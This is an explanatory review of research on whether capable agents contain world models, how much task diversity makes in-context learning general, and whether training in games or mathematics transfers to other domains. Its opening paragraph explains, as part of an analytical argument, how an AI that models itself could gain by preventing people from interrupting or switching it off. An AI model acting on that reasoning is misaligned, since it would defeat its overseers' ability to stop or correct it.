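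A system also needs a model of itself to resist being switched off. *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the supplement, predicts drives such as acquiring resources in a mind that understands "its environment and its own place within that environment". Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, but only 50 percent if people can interrupt it. Preventing interruptions would then raise its chances by 40 percentage points. Stockfish can't make that comparison, however well it plays, because its model contains only the game.

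### What a wide range of goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned a predictive model of it. This result might seem to close this gap. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, but Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A representation of the current state alone, like the board inside Othello-GPT, doesn't count.

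In their setting, a goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

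If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70 percent of the time. The agent can aim for the gate to open at most r times in ten pulls, or more than r times, and its first action reveals which goal it has chosen. Aiming for more than r succeeds 65 percent of the time when r is 6, and aiming for at most r succeeds 62 percent of the time when r is 7. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when r reaches 7, and an observer can infer that the lever's true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pulls would narrow the range.

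Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate on average. Its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state, choose its actions without randomness and accept goals as input. The goals must also involve more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026)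 extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

The theorem doesn't cover an individual game of chess or Sokoban, because captured pieces don't return and boxes can get permanently stuck. AlphaZero and the Sokoban network also don't accept a wide range of goals. The Sokoban network still learned part of a model, though the theorem doesn't imply that it would.

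The theorem also derives a world model from a capable agent's behaviour, but does not show that every system with a world model is a capable agent. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete model is a table of 2,000 probabilities (20 × 5 × 20), which has no goals. AIXI's predictor likewise cannot act without a separate planner. Richens and colleagues caution that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, and that the agent need not use this model to plan.

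The theorem also does not extend from one environment to others. The "general" agents of the title can pursue many goals in the environment they have learned, and the model describes only that environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of causes. Suppose two lights always come on together because one triggers the other. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which is the trigger, but it needs to know that to predict what happens when somebody disconnects one.

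Even for an agent that acts in the real world, the theorem doesn't guarantee the kind of self-model that MIRI's argument requires. The error bound is loose for rare events. With δ at 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047 when the chance that someone switches the agent off at a given step is 0.001, so the error can be nearly five times the probability. Permanent shutdown also violates the theorem's condition that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent that works for months among people who often interrupt it would have good practical reasons to learn about interruptions, but a chess program has no opportunity to learn about them.

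## How varied training must be before a general method wins

A chess network trains on one set of rules with one aim. Wentworth's claim is about networks trained on many different problems, but he didn't say how many are needed before a general method wins. Researchers have tried to find that number in small experiments, using problems simple enough that they know both the best specialized answer and the best general one.

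Most of these experiments use in-context learning, in which a trained network works out a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. For example, a language model given three dates rewritten in an unusual format can rewrite a fourth in the same way.

### A transformer that trains on M functions

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear functions as tasks. Each function has eight weights. To get an answer y from an input of eight numbers, it multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds some random noise. The experiment went like this:

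1. The researchers drew M functions at random from a bell curve and kept them fixed.
2. For each training sequence, they picked one of the M functions and generated 16 new inputs with their answers.
3. A transformer predicted each answer from the examples before it, without being told which function was in use.
4. After 500,000 training steps, they tested it on the M old functions and on new ones from the same bell curve.

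They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first, called dMMSE, knows the M functions and nothing else. It predicts with a weighted average of them, in which each function has a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Nothing can beat this on the training functions. The second is ridge regression, which ignores the M functions and calculates the weights from the examples:

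w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs, y the answers, and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least squares with a slight pull towards zero, and it is the best method if the function could be anything from the bell curve.

A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training functions are y = x and y = 3x, the noise variance is 0.25, and every test example has x = 1 and y = 5:

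| Examples seen | Slope according to dMMSE | Slope according to ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 4.92 |

The first predictor settles on the closest function it knows and stays there, however many examples it gets.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like dMMSE, doing as well as possible on those functions and badly on new ones. As the number of training functions grew further, it behaved less like dMMSE, and with 32,768 it handled new functions about as well as ridge regression.

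To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training on the same functions. The threshold was somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, the extra training made the network more like dMMSE, as one would expect, since dMMSE has the lowest possible training error. Above it, the extra training made the network more like ridge regression instead.

The researchers also tested a version of dMMSE that blurs the training functions into one another by the best possible amount, in case the transformer was only remembering them imprecisely. The transformer still beat this version on new functions.

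The threshold rose only to about 2^15 functions with 16 weights and 2^16 with 32. If each weight could take just ten values, there would be 10^8 possible functions with eight weights and 10^32 with 32, so the network needs to see only a tiny fraction of them. Weight decay lowered the threshold, which fits how it removed memorized answers in the modular addition network.

### From memorizing to learning

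Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with pictures in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. In one task, a scrambled 7 might be labelled 2. A transformer saw a series of labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next picture.

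The network's behavior went through three phases as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it memorized them all and labelled the first picture as accurately as the last. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from its training, so it was using the examples to identify the task. A large enough network trained on at least 8,192 tasks also improved on tasks it had not been trained on.

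After training only on digits, the network also learned to sort pictures of clothing as well as a network trained on clothing. Given 99 examples, it labelled the next picture correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a network that learned the task by gradient descent. On colour photographs, it scored 19 percent and gradient descent scored 15, where guessing gives 10. Its low score is therefore probably due more to the difficulty of learning from 99 photographs than to the narrowness of the method.

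This is a learning method inside a trained model, so learning methods and trained models aren't always as easy to separate as they are in AlphaZero. But this method only learns to sort things into labelled classes.

### Why a network would give up a better score

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. They compare a memorizing predictor with a general one and express the network's preference for memorizing as

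γ × N^(1−α) × (accuracy advantage of memorizing) − (extra complexity of memorizing),

where N is the number of training steps, and γ and α are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. A third constant adjusts the complexity term. To measure complexity, they ran ordinary file-compression programs on the code and data each predictor needs. With only these three constants, the formula accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions on linear regression (an average R² of 0.97).

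Early in training, N is small and the simpler general method wins. Later, memorizing's accuracy advantage can outweigh its complexity. Suppose α is 0.5, γ times the advantage is 1, and the complexity term is 100. Memorizing then overtakes the general method after 100², or 10,000, steps. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the complexity term and halves the advantage, memorizing overtakes it after 400², or 160,000, steps.

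This is good evidence that training favours short descriptions, at least in these small problems. But it also shows that compression doesn't always favour the general method. A list of functions takes a fixed number of bits to store and saves a few on every training sequence, so with enough data it saves more bits than it uses. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that larger networks favoured simplicity less and memorized more.

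They dispute Raventós and colleagues' conclusion that networks above the threshold only get more general with training. In a simpler problem, in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn, they saw the network drift slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks. The drift may take too long for anyone to see it finish.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds, which may explain the disagreement. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They also identified the circuits behind each strategy:

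- The general circuit looks for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checks what followed them. If A came after D three times out of four, it predicts A with a probability of about 75 percent.
- The memorizing circuit averages information about all the pairs of neighbouring symbols into a summary that identifies the chain, then looks up that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain.

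The first threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on how quickly the general circuit forms compared with memorization. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. At 94 chains, some networks became general and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting points. Slowing down the general circuit's formation roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network each chain's identity, raised the threshold tenfold.

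The second threshold depends on how many chains the network can store. Between the two thresholds, the network first generalizes and later memorizes. Above the second, it should keep generalizing however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues estimate the second threshold at roughly 7,000 chains, but they had to extrapolate because they couldn't train a network indefinitely.

How much variety is enough depends on the problem, the network and the length of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a simplified network for functions with ten weights. Its error on new functions rises during training with 10 tasks and falls with 100. Even a network that has learned a general method may later stop using it.

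### General over linear functions

Past the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' network can solve linear regression problems it has never seen, but it cannot do anything else. Its algorithm is general within one domain, although that domain is now a set of tasks instead of a set of positions. The distinction between mastering one domain and reasoning across domains therefore still applies.

Even within linear regression, the range of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each function as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the angle was narrow, the networks learned to handle new functions inside the training region but did badly far outside it, no matter how many functions they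 trained on. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, they handled functions in every direction.

In ten dimensions, a 120-degree region includes about 94 percent of directions, which makes that result less dramatic. But the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the region includes only 75 percent. Some test functions were also at least 55 degrees from any training function, so the networks did extend their method somewhat beyond their training.

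Specializing also has advantages. Given only a few examples, networks trained on a narrow region beat ordinary least squares inside that region because they could rule out most functions in advance. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, proved for a simplified transformer that adding training tasks can increase the error on test tasks if the two sets emphasize different directions.

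Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers also failed when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, or when the test functions were orthogonal to all the training functions. They suspect that too little variety in the training inputs caused the first failure, and their own tests gave this some support. If they are right, a network generalizes along the dimensions that vary in its training data.

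These failures also cast doubt on whether the networks carry out regression exactly. Some researchers have argued that transformers run gradient descent internally on the examples, which would make them learned optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, with a good fit as the objective. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that transformers trained on least squares do much worse than gradient descent itself when the answers come from an unfamiliar distribution. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of functions with 20 weights still had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples, although least squares can find the exact function from that many. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) warns against treating strong regression performance as proof of a generalizable procedure.

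### Several families of functions

Training becomes more varied when it mixes different kinds of function. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves. Given examples of either, the transformer identified the kind of function and predicted well. But its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together, with both contributing substantially.

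The network trained on two families seems to have learned two methods and a way to choose between them. It had become general within each family, but it treated those two families as the only ones that existed, just as dMMSE treats its training functions. We would expect this with only two families, since Raventós and colleagues' network also failed on new functions when it had trained on only a few. None of these studies trained a network on thousands of families to see whether there is a second threshold, above which it would generalize to new families.

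Learning one family of tasks may help a model learn others. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that transformers learned linear, quadratic and other kinds of regression faster together than separately. This suggests that the families share some structure, but it doesn't show that the models could handle an unfamiliar family.

### Text as a domain that contains others

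Text is the most important domain with many families of problems. The right next word often depends on what the text is about. In a physics textbook, for example, the masses and forces determine the acceleration on the next line.

The argument for breadth is that learning grammar and style can improve a network's predictions only so far. To predict better, the network has to model what the text describes and the person who wrote it. Suppose a worked problem ends in a three-digit number. Encoding the answer takes almost 10 bits (log2 of the 900 possibilities) if the predictor can't do the calculation, and almost none if it can. There are far too many such problems to store the answers in a table, so the network compresses text better by learning the methods that produce them.

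Raventós and colleagues thought their result might apply to language. If a moderate variety of tasks is enough, language models may be able to solve problems quite unlike the text they trained on. But the researchers pointed out that nobody knows how to divide text into tasks or count them. They also noted that, below the threshold, more data without more variety made their own networks worse at new functions.

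The objection is that a network could use many methods without being able to find new ones. People have written down how to do long division, balance a chemical equation and interpret a contract. A network could learn thousands of these methods separately, then recognize which one a text requires, as Yadlowsky and colleagues' network did with lines and waves. They suggest that large models' impressive in-context learning may also come from broad training coverage rather than a basic ability to generalize.

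Training would also do little to push a network beyond such a stock of methods. If a calculated number like the one above appears once in 10,000 words, working it out lowers the average prediction loss by about 0.001 bits per word. If known methods already handle 99 percent of these cases, a more general method lowers it by only another 0.00001 bits. Defenders can reply that one general method might take less space than thousands of special ones, but that would be true only if such a compact method exists.

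The objection gets weaker if the network can combine its methods. A thousand methods make a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples. A system that could reliably chain them together to solve problems with unfamiliar objects and rules would meet this report's definition of cross-domain reasoning, even if every method came from a textbook. Yadlowsky and colleagues' network couldn't add a line to a wave, but it was small, was trained on only two families of functions and couldn't write out intermediate steps, so its failure is weak evidence about current language models.

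The same question is clearer in mathematics, because its branches share one standard of proof. Outsiders can't check what was in the training data of OpenAI's models, so they can't tell whether the models' recent proofs used new methods or combined known ones.

### How to tell a method from a stock of methods

To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the regression experiment with games in place of regression tasks. They could invent thousands of small games with different rules, train networks on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of them with the same total amount of play, and test the networks on games from families left out of training. They would also need a counterpart to dMMSE, a program that plays each new game by choosing or mixing the best strategies from the training games.

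If networks only collect methods, their scores on a new game should depend on how closely it resembles a training game, and should stay near those of the comparison program. More training on the training games should not raise those scores. If there is a second threshold, networks beyond it should clearly beat that program, and more training on the same games should improve their scores on new ones, as happened with linear functions.

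The shape of the learning curve also matters. In the single-weight example, dMMSE was stuck at a slope of 3 after 16 examples, while ridge regression kept getting closer to 5. Similarly, a network with a fixed set of methods should stop improving at a new game once it has found the closest strategy it knows, but one with a general method should keep improving as it sees more of the game.

Looking inside a network would help show whether it uses a general method or looks up stored chains, but it might not be enough. By swapping one summary for another, Gibson and colleagues could show that a network was looking up stored chains. But they also found that the same kind of circuit can generalize if the summary has enough room and the training includes enough chains, because the summary can then hold the probabilities themselves instead of the chain's identity. Researchers would therefore have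 to find out what the summary contains, not just that the network uses one.

Existing language models are harder to test because nobody has a list of the methods in their training text. Researchers can still give them games invented after their training ended and measure how they improve with experience. A model that stops improving early may have run out of known strategies, or the game may be too hard. The test therefore also needs familiar games of similar difficulty for comparison.

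## Whether training in one domain improves reasoning in others

We can't use AlphaZero's chess network to test whether learning chess builds anything useful outside chess, because it can't take other kinds of problems as input. Other networks are easier to test. If practice in one structured domain makes a network better at unrelated ones, mastering a domain is more closely related to general reasoning than we would think from looking at narrow superhuman systems.

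Researchers have tested whether training in one domain improves reasoning in others in two ways. Some train a network from scratch on one artificial domain, retrain it for another and check whether the earlier training helped. Others take a language model that has already learned from text on nearly every subject, train it further on one domain and check whether it improves elsewhere. In the first case, any benefit must come from the artificial domain, because the network had seen nothing else. In the second, the further training may only have made the model use abilities it already had.

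### Cellular automata before chess

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each pattern, so a rule can be written in eight bits and there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some rules soon fill the row with a single value, some produce repeating patterns, and some produce patterns that look random. A few, such as Rule 110, produce complex patterns and can in principle carry out any computation.

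In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model. The networks were trained without any text, and each learned to predict the later states of a row that changed according to a single rule. The researchers then froze all but the first and last layers and retrained those two layers on three tasks. The first was an easy puzzle in which squares changed colour in a fixed order. The second was a harder puzzle in which shapes changed colour, turned and moved at the same time. The third was to predict the next move in strong players' chess games.

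Networks whose rule had produced complex patterns did better, on average, on all three tasks. Several of the most chaotic rules led to poor results on the hard puzzle and on chess, perhaps because their patterns were too random to learn from. The advantage on the puzzles was only in learning speed. Nearly all the networks solved them almost perfectly after enough training, so the researchers compared how long each took to reach 80 percent accuracy.

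The retraining limits what we can conclude. The new first layer learned to encode chess moves for the frozen layers, and the new last layer to convert their output into a predicted move. The frozen layers supplied useful features, such as ways of relating items at different points in a sequence, but the networks needed a large collection of chess games to learn how to use those features. Training on the automata gave them a better starting point for learning chess. That is much less than cross-domain reasoning, which would mean working out good moves from the rules or a few examples.

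The experiment also produced a result that fits poorly with the argument from compression. The next row depends only on the current one, so the shortest solution is the eight-bit rule. Yet the networks trained on complex rules gave more weight to the last ten rows than the other networks did, so they may have learned a more elaborate solution than they needed. That solution could be what helped with chess, since a table of eight entries would be no use there.

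### Cellular automata before text

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried a more varied version. Their automata are 12-by-12 grids whose cells have ten possible values, and the rule is a small network with random parameters. Each training sequence has its own rule, which the model has to work out from the earlier grids. The researchers removed the most predictable sequences by keeping only those that an ordinary compression program couldn't shrink by half.

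They trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this data, and then on text in the usual way. Their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6 percent lower than that of models trained only on text. A 6 percent reduction saves about 0.09 bits per token (log2 of 1/0.94). Before testing the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers also trained them on its practice problems. The share of test problems that a model solved at least once in 32 tries rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

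This involved even more retraining than the chess experiment, because the text training could change every parameter. Training on the automata can only have made text easier to learn from.

Even that benefit now looks doubtful. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment and at first found a similar gain, 5.4 percent. They then drew the starting values of the models' token representations from a much narrower range. This improved both kinds of model, but it helped the models trained without automata more, which closed the gap. Lee and colleagues' gain had persisted across model sizes, which they took as a sign that it was not an artifact of initialization.

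Stern and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of computing held fixed, training partly on automata, nested brackets or another artificial language never led to better predictions of text than training only on text. This was true even when the models had only 100 million tokens of text and were trained on them repeatedly.

The artificial data did help when it was added to the text training instead of replacing part of it. Automata and brackets improved the results with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage disappeared with a billion. So such data seems to teach models something they would learn anyway from more text. The models also forgot the artificial tasks once text training began. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout prevented this, but it didn't significantly improve their predictions of text.

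This research supports a weak kind of transfer. Some of the mechanisms a network uses to follow patterns are useful in several domains, and training in any of those domains can begin to build them. None of these networks solved problems in a new domain without first training on it.

### Gato

A third possibility is to train one network on many domains together. The best-known early attempt is Gato, which DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato used the same parameters for all 604 tasks it learned, which included playing Atari video games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

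Gato was evidence that one network can learn many skills, but much weaker evidence that the skills help one another. According to *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), Gato trained only on records of near-optimal play by other agents and needed examples of expert behaviour as a prompt during tests. A network could do all this by storing 604 skills separately. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) cites studies that found both positive and negative transfer between tasks learned together. To find out whether one skill improves another, researchers have to train on the first alone and measure the change in the second.

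### Games that raised mathematics scores

Several teams have done this with language models, using reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the video game Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object has been rotated. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has 7 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. Its average score on three mathematics tests that include pictures rose from 47.7 to 50.6, although the training included no equations or worked solutions. A version of the same model that other researchers had trained on mathematics scored 50.1.

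The result is less striking because most of the improvement in mathematics depended on instructions to think mathematically, not simply on playing Snake. The Snake prompts contained reasoning hints written by another language model, GPT-4o, such as a suggestion to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. In an additional experiment, training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score from 47.7 to 49.4 with the hints, but only to 48.0 without them.

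The hints mattered much less on a test of counting and arithmetic with pictures of blocks, where the score rose from 54.9 to 80.4 without hints and to 82.6 with them. But the model trained on mathematics also improved, to 79.3. Since training on Snake and training on mathematics had nearly the same effect on a third task, the most likely explanation is that both bring out an ability the model already had. Training on Snake with random labels had almost no effect, so the feedback did have to be correct.

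Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play against themselves at tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. These are the average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
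| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have mostly just learned to predict text. The last two had already been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, and they gained far less. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because Llama started slightly below Octothinker and gained a quarter as much. Playing games seems to have taught the base models much of what the other two had already learned from ordinary further training.

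### What three cards can teach

Training on poker alone produced most of SPIRAL's effect. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4 after training only on Kuhn poker and 44.5 after training on all three games. Each player in Kuhn poker can face only six different situations, so a complete strategy can be written in a few lines.

Such a small game seems unlikely to contain the knowledge needed for competition mathematics. Training consisted of 400 steps with 128 samples each. If every sample is a game that ends in a win, a draw or a loss, the results contain at most 51,200 × log2 3 bits of information, or about 10 kilobytes. That is enough to make some of a model's habits more common and others rarer, but the model must have learned from text what a prime number or a permutation is.

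Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that the model might have carried over from games to mathematics. They used another language model to classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. For example, it might compare losing one chip by folding with losing two by calling in poker, or solve an equation for n = 0 and then for n = 1 in mathematics. Calculating expected values carried over less, appearing in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions.

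Defenders of general reasoning can fairly argue that breaking a problem into cases is a general procedure, and that a model that practises it in poker and then uses it in algebra has transferred a real skill.

The harder question is whether the training created the ability or only made the model use it more often. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 10 percent of its attempts. It has a 97 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.9^32). Training that raises its success rate to 50 percent makes it much more reliable on a problem it could already solve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers still actively debate whether reinforcement learning also extends the range of problems a model can solve.

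Some gains come from learning the required answer format rather than from better reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and its score on the standard test MATH-500 rose from 13 to 65 percent. The untrained model scored low largely because it didn't give its answers in the required format. On GSM8K, where it already used the right format, the score rose only from 83 to 88 percent.

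### Later tests of game training

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. *Stratagem* (2026) proposes another way to train on games and uses SPIRAL for comparison. On AMC-23, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, its SPIRAL model scored 45 percent, while the untrained model scored 50 percent. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 percent on the same test. But AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop in *Stratagem* amounts to two problems and isn't strong evidence of a failed replication. *Stratagem*'s own result, a rise from 10 to 20 percent on a 30-problem test, calls for the same caution because it is a gain of only three problems.

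A larger comparison comes from Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 small games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, and then gave each copy 3,100 puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym:

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

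Training on games raised scores by 1.19 percentage points more than training on mathematics, with a 95 percent interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of puzzles, but not for variation between training runs. The more solid finding is that both kinds of training raised scores by 6 or 7 points. On tests with competition mathematics and real software projects, the changes were inconclusive.

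*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern that separates choosing an approach from carrying it out. Two models trained on artificial tasks both improved at mathematics on average, but one was better at long mechanical calculations and the other at identifying a problem's structure. The paper concludes that a preference for structural reasoning carries over to new domains, while accurate execution still requires training in each one. If so, game training should help most where a model can already perform the individual steps but organizes them poorly.

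### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined over 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other domains. The kind of training was a better predictor of transfer than the model's size or design. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other domains too, while those trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at tasks that don't require much reasoning.

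These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement from its own attempts, and another imitated the correct solutions of a larger model. Each figure below is an average over four tests:

| Kind of test | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
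| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The rise from 30.2 to 51.0 overstates how broadly the training transferred, because most of it comes from one planning test, on which the score went from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised the same score to 68.6. Such a large jump after either kind of training suggests that the base model may have had trouble answering in the expected form. Without this test, the average still rises from 36.6 to 46.2, with gains of 15 points on difficult science questions and 11 on programming.

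Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The relative gain is the rise divided by the starting score, so tests with low starting scores dominate the average. The planning test contributes a gain of 511 percent and the science test only 35 percent. A single test that the base model failed for a trivial reason can therefore produce a high index.

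The researchers found that reinforcement changes the model less, which would explain why it does less damage. The model's internal values and word probabilities stay closer to those of the original, and the words whose probabilities shift most are connectives such as "but" and "so". We would expect this if reinforcement mainly reorganizes reasoning the model can already do. Because the base model had already learned science and programming from text, we can't learn from this experiment what mathematics would do for a network that knew nothing else.

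### Reed's argument about AI research

AI companies now concentrate on programming and AI research, partly because they hope that automated researchers will quickly produce systems that excel at everything. Tom Reed disputes this. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would not soon produce superintelligence in every domain. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument runs as follows:

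1. Systems get good at what they practise.
2. For most valuable tasks, companies have no record of anyone doing the task. They have descriptions and advice, which is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.
3. Learning more efficiently from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't help either, because an isolated system can't check its success at tasks it doesn't yet understand. Some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until people make their choices.
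5. So most abilities will have to wait until companies deploy AI widely and learn from the results.

Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Even there, Reed says, the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. Companies also build training environments one at a time, each to fix a single weakness, which Reed takes as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't generalize far.

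The third step depends on how much transfer there is. Suppose that an example from another domain is worth a fraction t of an example from the right one:

useful examples = own examples + t × examples from elsewhere

If a system has no examples of a task and t = 0, it has nothing to learn the task from, as Reed says. But if t is one in a million, ten billion examples of programming help as much as 10,000 examples of the task. Reed's conclusion therefore holds only if transfer is close to absent or the tasks need information that no other domain contains.

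The experiments on games and mathematics show that t isn't always zero for a language model. But they don't refute Reed, because people do much of mathematics in writing, as they do with programming, and the models had read many worked solutions before they played any poker. Nobody has shown a similar gain in negotiating or running a company, where Reed thinks the written record leaves out the important part.

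In a comment on the essay, one reader objected to the assumption that generalization improves smoothly with more data, and cited grokking, in which it improves suddenly. The known cases of grokking are within a single domain, such as modular addition, so they don't show that practice at programming would suddenly improve reasoning about politics. The task-diversity threshold is a closer analogy, but the new tasks there also belonged to the same family as the old ones. The reader also suggested that companies could gather data cheaply by starting with industries where AI is easy to deploy. Here the reader accepts Reed's point that deployment is necessary, and disputes only how long it would take.

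Reed considers a further objection, that automated researchers need only invent a system that learns as efficiently as people do, which could then learn everything else on the job. Reed replies that the researchers couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a realistic variety of problems to test them on. Invented games would provide some variety, and an isolated data centre could create thousands of them. But a method that learns games with fixed rules and exact scores may not learn as well where the rules are unclear and feedback takes months.

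### Unfamiliar games and the software around a model

In GlyphBench, Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured how much one model improved after practising 100 games. Its average score on new rounds of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319, where 1 is the maximum. This comes close to a test of learning across games, but it shows generalization only within each game, not to unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's models on Craftax without first training them on it. In this game, a player explores nine floors, gathers resources and fights to survive. GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended heavily on how the game was presented. It earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward with the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7 percent with images and 0.3 percent with the game's original text descriptions. The model and the rules were the same each time, so the lowest score is weak evidence about whether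 Sol can plan.

The surrounding software, or harness, also affected the score. A basic harness gave the model the instructions and the history of the game. A second one organized the model's plans and landmarks into a compact memory and supplied guidance for the current floor. Sol's score levelled off at about 11 percent with the basic harness, however much reasoning the researchers allowed, but reached 15.8 percent with the second. The newer GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4 percent in a single game with the second harness.

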